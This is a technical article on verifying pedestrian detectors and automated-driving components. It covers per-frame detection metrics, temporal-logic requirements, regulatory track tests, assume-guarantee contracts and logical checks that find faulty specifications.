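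Precision and recall summarise the results. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of pedestrians that it finds. Raising the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian usually improves precision but reduces recall, and lowering it usually has the opposite effect.

The verification set contained 208,884 simulated images, of which 202,712 showed a pedestrian. The pedestrians were a woman in business clothes, a male construction worker and a child, none of whom had appeared in the training images. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran the tests. With a confidence threshold of 0.448, the detector made 198,457 correct detections, 990 false positives and 4,255 misses. Thus 99.5% of its detections were correct (its precision), and it detected 97.9% of the pedestrians (its recall).

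A false positive in this count is not always a false alarm on the road. If the network detects a distant child but draws the box so inaccurately that the overlap falls below 0.5, the program records a false positive, even though the car should brake. Borg and colleagues report that their team needed time to get used to this.

### What the average hides

The pedestrian detector alone produced 2.1 false positives per 1,000 images within 80 m, twice the limit. The anomaly detector reduced this to 0.15, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 m, misses rose from 165 to 2,927. This still satisfied the requirement, because the miss rate had been far below the 7% limit.

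Borg and colleagues also published results for particular groups of images. The miss rates below follow from their counts.

| Pedestrians | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m away | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Touching the edge of the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
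| Construction worker | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Of the three people, the child was missed most often, but mostly beyond 80 m, where the requirements do not apply. Within 80 m, the complete component missed only 0.6% of the images of the child. Whether the person was running made little difference.

The construction worker is more worrying. The anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 m, and 2,546 of these were images of him. The likely reason is his clothing, since the training figures wore casual or business dress. A mechanism meant to prevent unnecessary braking therefore works mainly against someone whose job is to stand in the road. (In the four full braking tests that included him, SMIRK did brake at once.)

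The high miss rate at the edge of the image barely affects the average, because only 1,031 images belong to that group. If the component had missed all of them, its overall recall would have fallen by 0.4 percentage points. Yet people at the edge of the image may be about to step in front of the car. Without the anomaly detector, there were 165 misses at the edge and 165 within 50 m, which suggests that nearly all the close-range misses were at the edge.

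Borg and colleagues label this group "occluded", but SMIRK's roads have no parked cars that could hide a pedestrian. In *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022) tested something closer to occlusion by an object. They trained a network of the same family on KITTI, a public collection of real street scenes, and pasted a picture of a parcel over the upper bodies of the pedestrians in the test images. The network's average precision for pedestrians, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, fell from 0.874 to 0.791. It lost the detection completely in 8.3% of the frames. A pasted parcel is a crude imitation of a person carrying one, but the experiment covers a situation that SMIRK's requirements leave out.

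### Why a score per frame is not a guarantee per encounter

To avoid hitting a pedestrian, the car needs to brake only once, in time. SMIRK's camera takes 10 images a second, so an encounter that starts 4 seconds before a possible collision gives the detector about 40 chances. Two detectors that each miss the pedestrian in 7% of images could still differ greatly in how many people they never detect. If one detector's misses were independent of each other, its chance of missing the same person 40 times in a row would be 0.07⁴⁰, which is effectively zero, whereas a detector that always missed the same people would never detect 7% of pedestrians.

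SMIRK's misses cluster. With the anomaly detector, the component missed about 2% of pedestrians within 80 m. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more, but 2.3% did. The written requirement allows only 1%. The published results show a pass because the testers compared the figure with a limit of 3%, which is a simple specification gap between the requirement and the test.

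The effect of a miss also depends on its cause, which recall does not take into account. If the pedestrian detector misses someone in one image, it can still detect them a tenth of a second later, after a car at 70 km/h has travelled 2 m. But once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter.

Perfect detection does not guarantee a good outcome either. Borg and colleagues ran 25 simulated encounters, and SMIRK started braking at the first possible image in every one, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m away while it was travelling at 16 m/s, and it hit her at 15.99 m/s. SMIRK had still met its main requirement, which is only to start braking.

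### Requirements on sequences of frames

Scores for single frames do not reveal unstable classifications like those in the Uber crash in Tempe, but a requirement can refer to several frames at once. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents spatio-temporal perception logic for writing such requirements. Like STL, it has operators such as "always" and "eventually", but its formulas can also refer to individual objects, their classes and the areas their boxes cover.

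One of their requirements is that a new object must receive a class within a second and then keep it until it disappears. For objects that already have a class, their formula amounts to

□ ∀i@x ( C(i) > 0 → □ ∀j ( (F − x ≥ 1 ∧ j = i) → C(j) = C(i) ) )

C(i) is the class of object i, with 0 for "not yet classified". The symbol ∀ means "for every", and "@x" stores the number of the frame in which the formula selects object i. F is the number of the current frame, so F − x is the number of frames since then. The formula requires that once an object is classified, the object with the same identity must keep that class in every later frame in which it appears.

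Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked this on six frames from KITTI, processed by an existing detector. Object 2 came out as follows.

| Frame | Time (s) | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cyclist | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.04 | cyclist | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.08 | pedestrian | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.12 | cyclist | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.16 | pedestrian | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | cyclist | 0.62 |

The sequence violates the requirement at frame 2. If that seems too strict, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the correct class in at least four frames out of five. Let p mean that the object has the correct class in the current frame, and let ○ᵏp mean that p holds k frames later. At most one frame in five may be wrong, so in any pair of frames among the five, at least one must be right. One way to write this, for every frame with four more after it, is

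□ ⋀ ( ○ʲp ∨ ○ᵏp ), for all j and k with 0 ≤ j < k ≤ 4

where ⋀ joins the ten possible pairs with "and", and ∨ means "or". If object 2 is really a cyclist, frames 0 to 4 contain three correct classes and so do frames 1 to 5. Both groups fail. If it is a pedestrian, each contains only two correct classes, so the sequence fails either way.

The first requirement, like an invariant, can be checked without correct labels, but a detector that classifies everyone as a cyclist satisfies it. The second needs correct labels, which even published datasets do not always provide. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' program found inconsistencies in KITTI's labels.

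Both also depend on the object numbers, which the researchers assigned by hand for this example. In frame 4, box 2 is almost exactly where box 3 is in frames 3 and 5, so the apparent change of class in that frame probably comes from the numbering. The one in frame 2 comes from the classifier.

The four-in-five rule protects each pedestrian if every sequence of five consecutive frames must pass, because the detector can then never miss the same person twice within five frames. SMIRK's version requires only 99% of sequences to pass. The other 1% may all come from a few encounters, and the rule would not protect those pedestrians.

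### Track tests

Regulators test the whole encounter between a car and a pedestrian. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it in May 2024. The system must brake for pedestrians at car speeds up to 73 km/h, and in the track tests the car must not touch the dummy.

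The tests take place in daylight and in the dark. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had asked for this because its research had found that existing systems performed poorly in the dark.

UN Regulation 152, in force since 2020, covers cars and vans in many countries outside the United States. Its pedestrian test takes place in daylight, with the car travelling at 20 to 60 km/h and a dummy crossing the road at 5 km/h. At the higher speeds, the car may still hit the dummy if it has slowed down enough. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a spring 2026 commentary by the law firm Nelson Mullins, gives 1 September 2029 as the deadline for most manufacturers to comply with the US standard, unless the date changes.

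| Requirement | Who or what supplies the truth | Cases | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | simulator | upright figures on an empty rural road in daylight | 7% misses within 50 m; overlap of 0.5 |
| AMLAS example | people who label images | people on or near a crossing | boxes up to 10% too large; accuracy of 0.93 |
| Constant class | nobody | any recording with numbered objects | none |
| Correct class in four frames of five | people who label images | any recording with numbered objects | one wrong frame in five |
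| FMVSS 127 | staff who place the dummy | set manoeuvres on a track, in daylight and in the dark | no contact |
| UN Regulation 152 | staff who place the dummy | a dummy crossing in daylight | no contact at lower speeds; a slower impact at higher ones |

A track test avoids most of the difficulties with boxes and frames, since anyone can see whether the car has hit the dummy. It also includes the brakes and the road surface, which a detector's score leaves out. But the test still needs an exact description, which can also be wrong. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the scenario for a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction.

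The larger weakness is the small number of encounters. A car that fails to stop for one pedestrian in 20 has a 60% chance of passing ten independent runs in a row (0.95¹⁰). The runs are also nearly identical, so even a perfect record is weak evidence that the car will stop for a pedestrian who does not look or move like the dummy.

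## Contracts that state assumptions as well as guarantees

A target such as "detect pedestrians within 30 m" leaves out the car's speed, its brakes and the road surface, which determine whether it can stop in time. An assume-guarantee contract states such conditions as assumptions, alongside the component's guarantees. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the contract includes the environment E as well as the specification S, so the people who build and buy the component can see both.

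### What "within 30 m" assumes

Suppose a pedestrian stands still in the road, and the car must stop within 30 m of the point where it first comes within range. Let v be the car's speed in m/s, τ the delay before the brakes engage, a the deceleration and d the available distance. The car covers vτ before it starts braking and v²/2a while braking, so it stops in time if

vτ + v²/2a ≤ d.

Multiplying by 2a and collecting the terms gives v² + 2aτv − 2ad ≤ 0. Solving this quadratic for v gives the highest safe speed:

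v ≤ −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s² on a dry road, the limit is −3.5 + √(12.25 + 420) = 17.3 m/s, or about 62 km/h. If a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the limit falls to −2 + √(4 + 240) = 13.6 m/s, or about 49 km/h.

A car travelling at 62 km/h on the wet road needs 46 m to stop, so it reaches the pedestrian at about 41 km/h even though its detector met the target. Besides speed and friction, the target has hidden assumptions about delay and the pedestrian's movement. A delay of one second lowers the dry limit to 53 km/h. The pedestrian must also stand still, because the car takes about three seconds to stop from 62 km/h, and someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time.

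The assumptions in a contract for the whole braking function would be that the pedestrian stands still and is visible from 30 m, and that the car's speed is within the limit for the road's actual friction. The guarantee would be that the car stops in time. Anyone who signs it can see that somebody must keep the car below 49 km/h in the wet. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) consider this the main benefit for manufacturers who buy parts from suppliers. When such projects go wrong and both sides have to rework their designs, it is often because nobody fully described the conditions of use.

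### When a component satisfies a contract

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, define contracts in terms of runs. A run is a complete history of the relevant quantities, such as speed, distance and brake pressure. Any statement about the system corresponds to the set of runs in which it is true. A contract is a pair C = (A, G), where A is the set of runs in which the assumptions hold and G the set in which the guarantee holds. A component M is the set of runs it can produce, and it satisfies the contract if and only if

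M ∩ A ⊆ G.

The guarantee must hold whenever the component runs under the assumed conditions. The braking function violates its contract if the car fails to stop for a pedestrian at 55 km/h on a dry road, but not if the car hits someone at 60 km/h on a wet road, because that run lies outside A. Investigators of the wet-road collision can then turn to whoever let the car go that fast in the rain.

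The condition can also be written M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains all the runs outside A. Benveniste and colleagues usually replace G with G ∪ ¬A and call the result the canonical form. This does not change which components satisfy the contract, and it keeps the formulas for combining contracts short. The guarantees in the formulas below are in this form.

### Refinement

A manufacturer often has a contract in mind and receives an offer from a supplier with a slightly different one. The offer C = (A, G) can safely replace the original C′ = (A′, G′) if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

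A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

The signs point in opposite directions because a weaker assumption allows more runs and a stronger guarantee allows fewer. Benveniste and colleagues call this relation dominance, but most later work calls it refinement. When C refines C′, every component that satisfies C also satisfies C′.

Here are two invented offers for each of two components. The times run from the moment the pedestrian comes within 30 m.

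| Component | | Manufacturer's contract | Offer that refines it | Offer that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | assumes | daylight | daylight or dusk | daylight without rain |
| | guarantees | report within 0.3 s | report within 0.2 s | report within 0.1 s |
| Braking | assumes | report within 0.3 s, dry road, at most 62 km/h | report within 0.4 s, otherwise the same | report within 0.2 s, otherwise the same |
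| | guarantees | car stops within 30 m | car stops within 30 m | car stops within 28 m |

The detector in the last column may fail in the rain, and the brakes may fail if the report takes 0.3 seconds, a delay the manufacturer's contract allows. A buyer who compared only guarantees would still choose these offers, because they have the best guarantees.

### Composition

Let C_P = (A_P, G_P) be the manufacturer's contract for perception and C_B = (A_B, G_B) the one for braking. The contract for the two components together is

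G = G_P ∩ G_B
A = (A_P ∩ A_B) ∪ ¬(G_P ∩ G_B)

The combined guarantee is both guarantees. The combined assumption is weaker than both assumptions together, A_P ∩ A_B. The brakes assume a report within 0.3 seconds, but the detector already guarantees this, so it makes no sense to demand it from the road or the driver.

The last part of the formula removes that demand. It adds to A every run in which one of the components breaks its guarantee. For example, a run in daylight, on a dry road, at 55 km/h, in which the report comes late, violates the brakes' assumption and so is not in A_P ∩ A_B. It is still in A because the detector broke its guarantee. Adding such runs does no harm, since two correct components never produce them. The outside world now has to provide only daylight, a dry road and a speed of at most 62 km/h. Benveniste and colleagues prove that if each component satisfies its own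 contract, the pair satisfies the combined one.

In practice, engineers usually start with a contract (A, G) for the whole car and want to know whether the contracts for its parts are enough. For two parts, they have to check three conditions:

- G_P ∩ G_B ⊆ G
- A ∩ G_B ⊆ A_P
- A ∩ G_P ⊆ A_B

If the car's contract assumes daylight and a speed of at most 62 km/h but does not mention the road surface, the last condition fails. The brakes assume a dry road, and neither the car's assumptions nor the detector's guarantee provides one. A program can find this omission without any information about tyres, provided that somebody wrote the dry-road assumption into the brakes' contract.

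One component can also have several contracts. The same brakes might have one contract for dry roads, up to 62 km/h, and another for wet roads, up to 49 km/h. Their conjunction has the assumption A₁ ∪ A₂ and the guarantee G₁ ∩ G₂, so it applies on either surface, with the guarantee for that surface. Benveniste and colleagues use the same operation for faults. One of their contracts guarantees the correct output as long as the control unit works, and another guarantees no dangerous output as long as the monitoring unit works. The conjunction assumes only that the two units do not fail at the same time.

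### Requirements rewritten as contracts

*Validating Industrial Requirements with a Contract-Based Approach* (Bernaerts, Oakes and colleagues, 2019) applies contracts to a real automotive part, an electronic differential lock from the manufacturer Dana Belgium. When closed, the lock forces both wheels on an axle to turn at the same speed, which improves traction on slippery ground but can make the wheels slip in a bend.

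For each written requirement, the engineer chooses a sentence pattern, such as "if P has occurred, S follows", and a scope, which functions much like an assumption because it states when the pattern applies. A program then translates the contract into signal temporal logic and checks it on simulated runs.

One requirement was that the system must close the lock after receiving a command from the driver. It did not limit when this applied, but the engineer had to choose a scope and so had to ask when it should apply. For example, a system without power cannot obey the command.

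The researchers also describe two more serious problems.

- The system had to report its state to the stability control "within" a certain time. The researchers first took this as the time allowed for answering a query. The engineer responsible for the requirement had meant the interval between regular reports, which was later set at 10 milliseconds.
- The lock had to stay closed for a set time after shutdown, but it also had to open when the system started. If the driver restarted the vehicle within that time, the two requirements conflicted. A note elsewhere in the requirements gave priority to starting up, and the researchers moved this rule into the contract itself.

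A conversation with the engineer revealed the misreading, and writing the contract gave the researchers a reason to have that conversation. The logic did not detect the misreading because the wrong contract was well formed. As printed in the paper, another requirement uses the same constant for the minimum and maximum length of a pulse, so only a pulse of exactly that length would count. Bernaerts and colleagues do not mention this. They caution that a contract that holds in simulation may still fail in a case that nobody simulated.

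In *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023) used contracts to design a system from the top down. Their aircraft must drive itself from the gate to the runway, follow the painted centreline and stop at the marked lines. They divided the task among a route generator, a trajectory generator, a trajectory follower and a state estimator, which works out where the aircraft is. Each component's contract assumes that the neighbouring components meet their guarantees.

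The errors of the last two components add up. If the follower keeps the estimated position within δ₁ of the centreline, and the estimate is within δ₂ of the true position, the aircraft is within δ₁ + δ₂ of the centreline. To take invented figures, if the aircraft must stay within 1.5 m of the centreline and the follower is accurate to 0.5 m, the estimate can be off by at most 1 m. The designers thus derive the estimator's accuracy requirement from the aircraft's tolerance. The AMLAS limit of 5 pixels for a pedestrian detector had no such derivation.

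The work was slow because no library of formal models existed, so Pinto and colleagues had to define even basic concepts such as routes and maps from scratch. They expect that allowing for unforeseen obstacles, which any real airport would require, could force them to rebuild all the models. They also split each contract into a part about the order of events and a part about the data, and checked the parts with different tools. They never formally recombined the parts, so their argument depends on an unchecked assumption that the two do not interfere.

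### Perception contracts

Designers can require a neural network that estimates state from camera images to have an error below 1 m, but they cannot prove that it does. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed perception contracts for this situation. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) let x be the true state, such as the distance to the car ahead, and h(x, e) be the perception component's estimate of x in environment e, such as rain. A perception contract M assigns to each x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and it must meet two conditions.

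- **Conformance:** for every state in a safe region R and every environment in a chosen set E′, the actual estimate h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any estimate from M(x) while the system is in R, the system stays in R.

Conformance concerns only the network, and everything else falls under correctness. For the wet road, suppose that the controller brakes when the estimated distance falls to 30 m. At 45 km/h the car needs 25.8 m to stop, so the estimate can safely be up to 4.2 m too long. At 49 km/h no overestimate is safe. An estimate that is too short only makes the car brake early. The tolerable error therefore depends on speed and friction, and a single accuracy figure for the detector would be too strict for some situations or too lax for others.

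Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learn such contracts from data. Their method samples states and environments, runs the perception component on each, and fits a typical estimate for every state. It then fits a radius around that estimate which is large enough to include the desired share of the samples. If p̂ is the share of n samples that conform, the true share p satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

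p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n).

To be 99.9% sure that the true share of estimates that satisfy the contract is at most one percentage point below the measured share, an engineer needs about 34,500 samples. This formula applies only to a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, whereas the published algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. Measuring the share on fresh samples would avoid the problem. A more basic limit is that, at 99% conformance, one estimate in a hundred violates the contract, and the proof of correctness does not cover it.

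A contract with a large radius is easy to conform to but may be too loose to keep the system safe. Li and colleagues therefore narrow the range of environments until they find either a contract that is both conformant and correct, or an environment in which the system fails. They applied the method to an automated landing system, which guides an aircraft down from 2,300 m away by camera, and to a drone that flies through a series of gates. They found conditions under which they could prove each system safe, and for the landing system they also found conditions that break its requirements. They mention a sun low on the horizon as one risky condition. The method produces assumptions about the environment as well as a requirement for the network.

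Because conformance is judged from samples, the guarantees become probabilities. Pinto and colleagues point out that tests of a network cover only part of the conditions in A, so the measured probability applies only to that part. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) states that engineers must keep the assumptions behind each such guarantee when they combine guarantees. For example, they cannot use a detector's 99% reliability in daylight in a calculation about night driving.

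The probability of satisfying a contract can also mislead when the assumptions rarely hold. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking contracts on simulated runs, defines it as the probability that a random run satisfies "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantee holds". Suppose the assumptions hold in only 10% of runs and the guarantee fails in half of these. The probability is still 95%, because every run in which the assumptions don't hold counts as a success. Readers of such a figure also need to know how often the assumptions held.

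### Contracts monitored in a driving simulator

In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta used contracts to find out which part of a driving system caused crashes. They tested InterFuser, an existing AI driver, in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. InterFuser drove a car in the middle lane of a motorway while two other cars moved around it.

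The contract for the whole system was that the tested car never runs into a car ahead. The researchers divided this contract between the environment and the tested car, then divided the car into two components.

- **Perception** had to place each other car in the correct lane and not estimate it as more than 2 m farther ahead than it was.
- **Control** had to brake whenever the estimated gap was no more than the braking distance, v²/2a, plus 1 m.

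They set *a* at 4.6 m/s², a value they say they "eyeballed" from the literature. A program proved that the contracts for the parts implied the contract for the whole, and monitors then checked every contract in 288 simulated runs. CARLA supplies the ground truth, so the monitors could compare it with what InterFuser perceived.

The tested car crashed in 62 runs. In 57 of these, at some point in the final dangerous stretch before the crash, it failed to brake when it should have. Perception violated its contract in 56 of the 57, control did so in 52, and both did in 51. In two more crashes, only perception violated its contract. In the remaining three, the tested car and its components satisfied all their contracts, but another car hit the tested car from behind and dragged it along, and the crash detector wrongly counted this as a frontal collision.

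Goyal and colleagues then split control into a planner, which calculates a safe distance, and a decision component, which applies the brakes. In some crashes the planner detected the danger but the decision component did not brake. In others the planner miscalculated the distance, typically when another car was only partly in the lane. A crash count alone would not have shown the developers this difference.

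The monitors checked a weaker contract than the one the researchers had proved sufficient. InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 m, so the monitors counted a car as "ahead" only within that distance. But a car braking at 4.6 m/s² needs more than 20 m to stop from any speed above 49 km/h. At 60 km/h, for example, the original contract requires braking for a car 25 m ahead, but the monitored version does not.

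The conclusion about the environment is also doubtful. No environment contract failed between the first dangerous moment and a crash, and the researchers infer that their assumptions about the environment were correct. This period begins too late to test them, because when another car cuts in, the assumption fails at the step from safety into danger. The contract that forbids such a step failed in 146 of the 288 runs, and the researchers themselves attribute failures of this kind to other cars cutting in. By their formula, the tested car still had room to stop during the final dangerous stretch in only one of the 62 crashes. (The formula treats the car ahead as stationary, so the true number may be higher.)

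### When an assumption fails on the road

A contract guarantees nothing once its assumptions are false, and engineers cannot control some of what it assumes, such as the weather and how other drivers behave. A critic could therefore say that contracts only move the danger from the guarantee, which engineers test, to the assumptions, which they take for granted. The usual reply is that the car can monitor its assumptions and change its behaviour when one fails. This works well for speed, which every car measures. If the contract assumes a speed of at most 62 km/h, a limiter can enforce that.

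Weather is harder, even for a perfect monitor. Suppose a car at 62 km/h reaches a wet stretch of road, detects it at once and slows to 49 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s². This takes 1.8 seconds and 28 m, during which the car cannot stop within 30 m for a pedestrian. It would have to slow down before reaching the wet road, so the monitor would have to predict that the assumption will fail. Real monitors are also imperfect, since a rain sensor detects water on the windscreen and not the grip of the tyres. When another driver cuts in, there may be no useful warning, because the cut-in both breaks the assumption and creates the danger.

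The car cannot directly monitor the conformance of its perception component either, because it has no ground truth on the road. Miao and colleagues get around this by using the contract in reverse. Given an estimate y, they work out all the true states that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(y) = { x : y ∈ M(x) }

If the contract allows errors of up to 4 m, an estimate of 30 m means the true distance is between 26 and 34 m. The controller then acts on the most dangerous possibility, 26 m. Miao and colleagues tested this in simulation on cruise controllers that use a camera to keep their lane and their distance from the car ahead. They used 45 scenarios with varied weather in which the original system had become unsafe. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*,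 had used a similar method to land a quadcopter safely on a pad, where a controller without it failed.

Miao and colleagues suspect that the true state lay outside the calculated set in the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe. They had learned the set from data, and it did not always cover the perception component's errors. If fog makes a distance estimate 8 m too long, a controller that allows for an error of only 4 m will brake too late because it cannot detect the larger error.

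The method also relies on experts to list the conditions that affect the perception component, such as rain and fog. If they forget low sun, engineers will not collect data for it or build a monitor for it. Every listed assumption can then be satisfied even as the car drives into glare.

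## Gaps that logical checks expose before any system is run

A program can find some specification gaps by examining a contract's formulas alone, before there is any detector to test. It cannot find that the contract omits low sun, because glare does not appear in the formulas. The table gives an example of each main kind of gap that it can find.

| Gap | Pedestrian example | Can logic alone find it? |
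|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | The contract covers people who stand or walk, but not someone lying in the road. | Only by comparison with a broader formal requirement |
| Missing bound | The detector must report a pedestrian "eventually". | No |
| Contradiction | A report must come in the first half second of a run, but none may come in the first second. | Yes |
| Demand no system can meet | The car must sound a warning one second before a pedestrian steps off the kerb. | Yes, if the contract states which signals the system controls |
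| Always-true formula | At some moment in the first two seconds, if the detector is reporting the pedestrian, it goes on doing so for a second. | Yes |
| Vacuous trigger | The detector must report anyone within 25 m, but nobody comes that close in any test. | No, this takes test runs or a model of the system |
| Unobservable predicate | The car must brake when the true distance is 25 m, but it has only an estimate. | No, someone must list what the component can sense |
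| Wrong assumption | The road is always dry. | No |

### Contradictions and formulas that are always true

Most logical checks test satisfiability, meaning whether at least one possible run makes a formula φ true. A program called a solver either finds such a run or proves that none exists. If none exists, φ contains a contradiction and no system can satisfy it. The solver then repeats the search for "not φ". If no run satisfies "not φ", then every run satisfies φ, so φ is a tautology and any system would pass a test against it.

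Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, wrote a program that applies these and other checks to formulas closely related to STL. They also ran an online survey in which people with a working knowledge of temporal logic translated English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that a car's speed v must exceed 100 at some point in the first 30 seconds and then remain above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in formal logic wrote

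◇[0,30] ( v > 100 → □[0,20] v > 100 )

Every run satisfies this formula, as two cases show.

- Suppose v is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds. The "if" part is false at that moment, so the "if … then" statement is true, and "eventually" needs only one such moment.
- Suppose v is above 100 throughout the first 30 seconds. Then at time 0 the next 20 seconds are all above 100, so the "then" part is true.

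A parked car therefore satisfies the formula. The mistake is easy to make because "if … then" is the usual partner of "always", whereas "eventually" nearly always needs "and". A correct version is

◇[0,30] □[0,20] v > 100

The parked car violates this formula. A car already doing 110 at the start satisfies it, so if "exceed" means that the speed must rise past 100 during the run, the formula needs another condition.

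Dokhanchi and colleagues also checked formulas from an earlier study of VISPEC, a tool that turns diagrams into temporal logic. The participants in that study were twenty people from Arizona State University with little or no experience of requirements and ten people from industry with such experience. Each received ten English requirements for a car. The researchers put 87 of the resulting specifications through three checks in turn, setting aside any that failed.

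| Check | Specifications checked | Faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction or tautology | 87 | 5 |
| Redundant part | 82 | 9 |
| Part with no effect | 73 | 5 |

In total, 19 of the 87 specifications (22%) were faulty, and one repeated the tautology from the survey. The other 68 passed but could still be wrong. If a participant had typed 40 seconds instead of 30, the program could not have detected the error, because it never compares the formula with the English sentence.

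### Parts of a formula that do nothing

Redundancy and vacuity checks look for parts of a formula that make no difference. They rely on entailment, where φ entails ψ if no run satisfies "φ and not ψ". A solver can test this.

To check for redundancy, the program removes one of the conditions joined by "and" and tests whether the others entail it. One VISPEC participant translated the requirement about staying above 100 as

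◇[0,30] v > 100 ∧ ◇[0,20] v > 100

The 30-second condition is redundant, since any car that exceeds 100 within 20 seconds also does so within 30. Deleting it would not repair the formula, because the rest of the formula does not require the car to stay above 100.

Deletion can even preserve the mistake. Another requirement was that at every moment of the first 40 seconds, the speed must exceed 100 at some point in the next 10. A participant wrote

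□[0,40] v > 100 ∧ □[0,40] ◇[0,10] v > 100

The program reported the condition with ◇ as redundant, but that condition is the correct translation. The other condition is wrong because it requires the car to exceed 100 the whole time. A redundancy warning is therefore a reason to reread the requirement rather than shorten the formula.

A vacuity check replaces one occurrence of a condition with "false" and tests whether the original formula entails the altered one. If it does, that occurrence had no effect. Take the formula

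◇[0,10] ( d ≤ 25 ∨ ◇[0,10] d ≤ 50 )

where d is the distance to the pedestrian. The condition d ≤ 25 has no effect, because anyone within 25 m is also within 50 m. A solver that treats the two conditions as unrelated letters will miss this. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore first divide the distances into ranges that do not overlap, here "up to 25 m" and "over 25 and up to 50 m", and rewrite both conditions in terms of them.

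These checks can be slow. Most of the faulty formulas the paper lists took between 7 seconds and about 2 minutes to check, but one took 11 hours. Such delays are acceptable when checking a contract that engineers will use for years, but not in a tool meant to respond while someone types.

### Vacuity that appears only in test runs

A formula can pass all these checks and still go untested. Consider

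□[0,5] ( d ≤ 25 → ◇[0,0.5] report )

Nothing is wrong with the formula, but any run in which the pedestrian stays more than 25 m away satisfies it vacuously. To find such runs, Dokhanchi and colleagues test each run against a second formula, under which the trigger never occurs in the first 5 seconds: □[0,5] ¬(d ≤ 25). A run in which the pedestrian first comes within 25 m at 6 seconds is still vacuous, because the original formula covers only triggers in the first 5 seconds.

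One study checked requirements against runs of a simulated automatic gearbox. Under one requirement, the car must not leave first gear within 2.5 seconds of shifting into it. In 1,994 of 2,000 runs, the car never shifted into first gear in the period that counted, so those runs met the requirement vacuously and only six tested it. For a similar rule about shifting from second gear to first and back, 1,989 of 2,000 runs were vacuous.

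Another gearbox requirement contains the survey participant's mistake. In English, the car must reach a speed of 80 within 10 seconds, and from then on the engine must stay below 4,500 revolutions per minute. The formula in the paper is

◇[0,10] ( v ≥ 80 → □[0,30] ω ≤ 4500 )

where ω is the engine speed. It has "if … then" where the English has "and", so a car that starts from rest satisfies it immediately. In 1,996 of 2,000 runs the car never reached 80 in time. The formula counts all of these as passes, but according to the English sentence they are all failures.

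### Requirements that conflict

*Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Mallozzi, 2021), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, uses satisfiability to find conflicts between contracts. For a contract with assumption ψ and guarantee φ, a solver checks three formulas.

- If ψ is unsatisfiable, no environment is acceptable.
- If φ is unsatisfiable, no system can meet the guarantee.
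- If "ψ and φ" is unsatisfiable, the system can meet the guarantee only where the assumption fails.

When a check fails, the solver returns a set of statements that cannot all be true, and Mallozzi's tool traces them to the goals they came from.

Many practical conflicts arise only in certain situations, and consistency checks miss them. Suppose a car must brake whenever a pedestrian is within 25 m, and must not brake while a lorry is less than 5 m behind. The rules are consistent because many runs satisfy both, and they conflict only when a pedestrian and a lorry are within those distances at the same time.

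A realizability check finds this conflict by determining whether any system could meet the guarantees in every environment the assumptions allow. Let x be everything the environment does during a run and y everything the system does.

- φ is satisfiable if φ(x, y) is true for some x and some y.
- φ is realizable if there is a strategy f such that φ(x, f(x)) is true for every allowed x, where each action of f depends only on what has happened so far.

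The braking rules are not realizable because the environment can produce a pedestrian and a lorry together. A warning one second before someone steps off the kerb is not realizable either. It is satisfiable, since a car might happen to sound its horn at the right moment, but no strategy can depend on the future. (This is also Jackson and Zave's third rule for specifications.)

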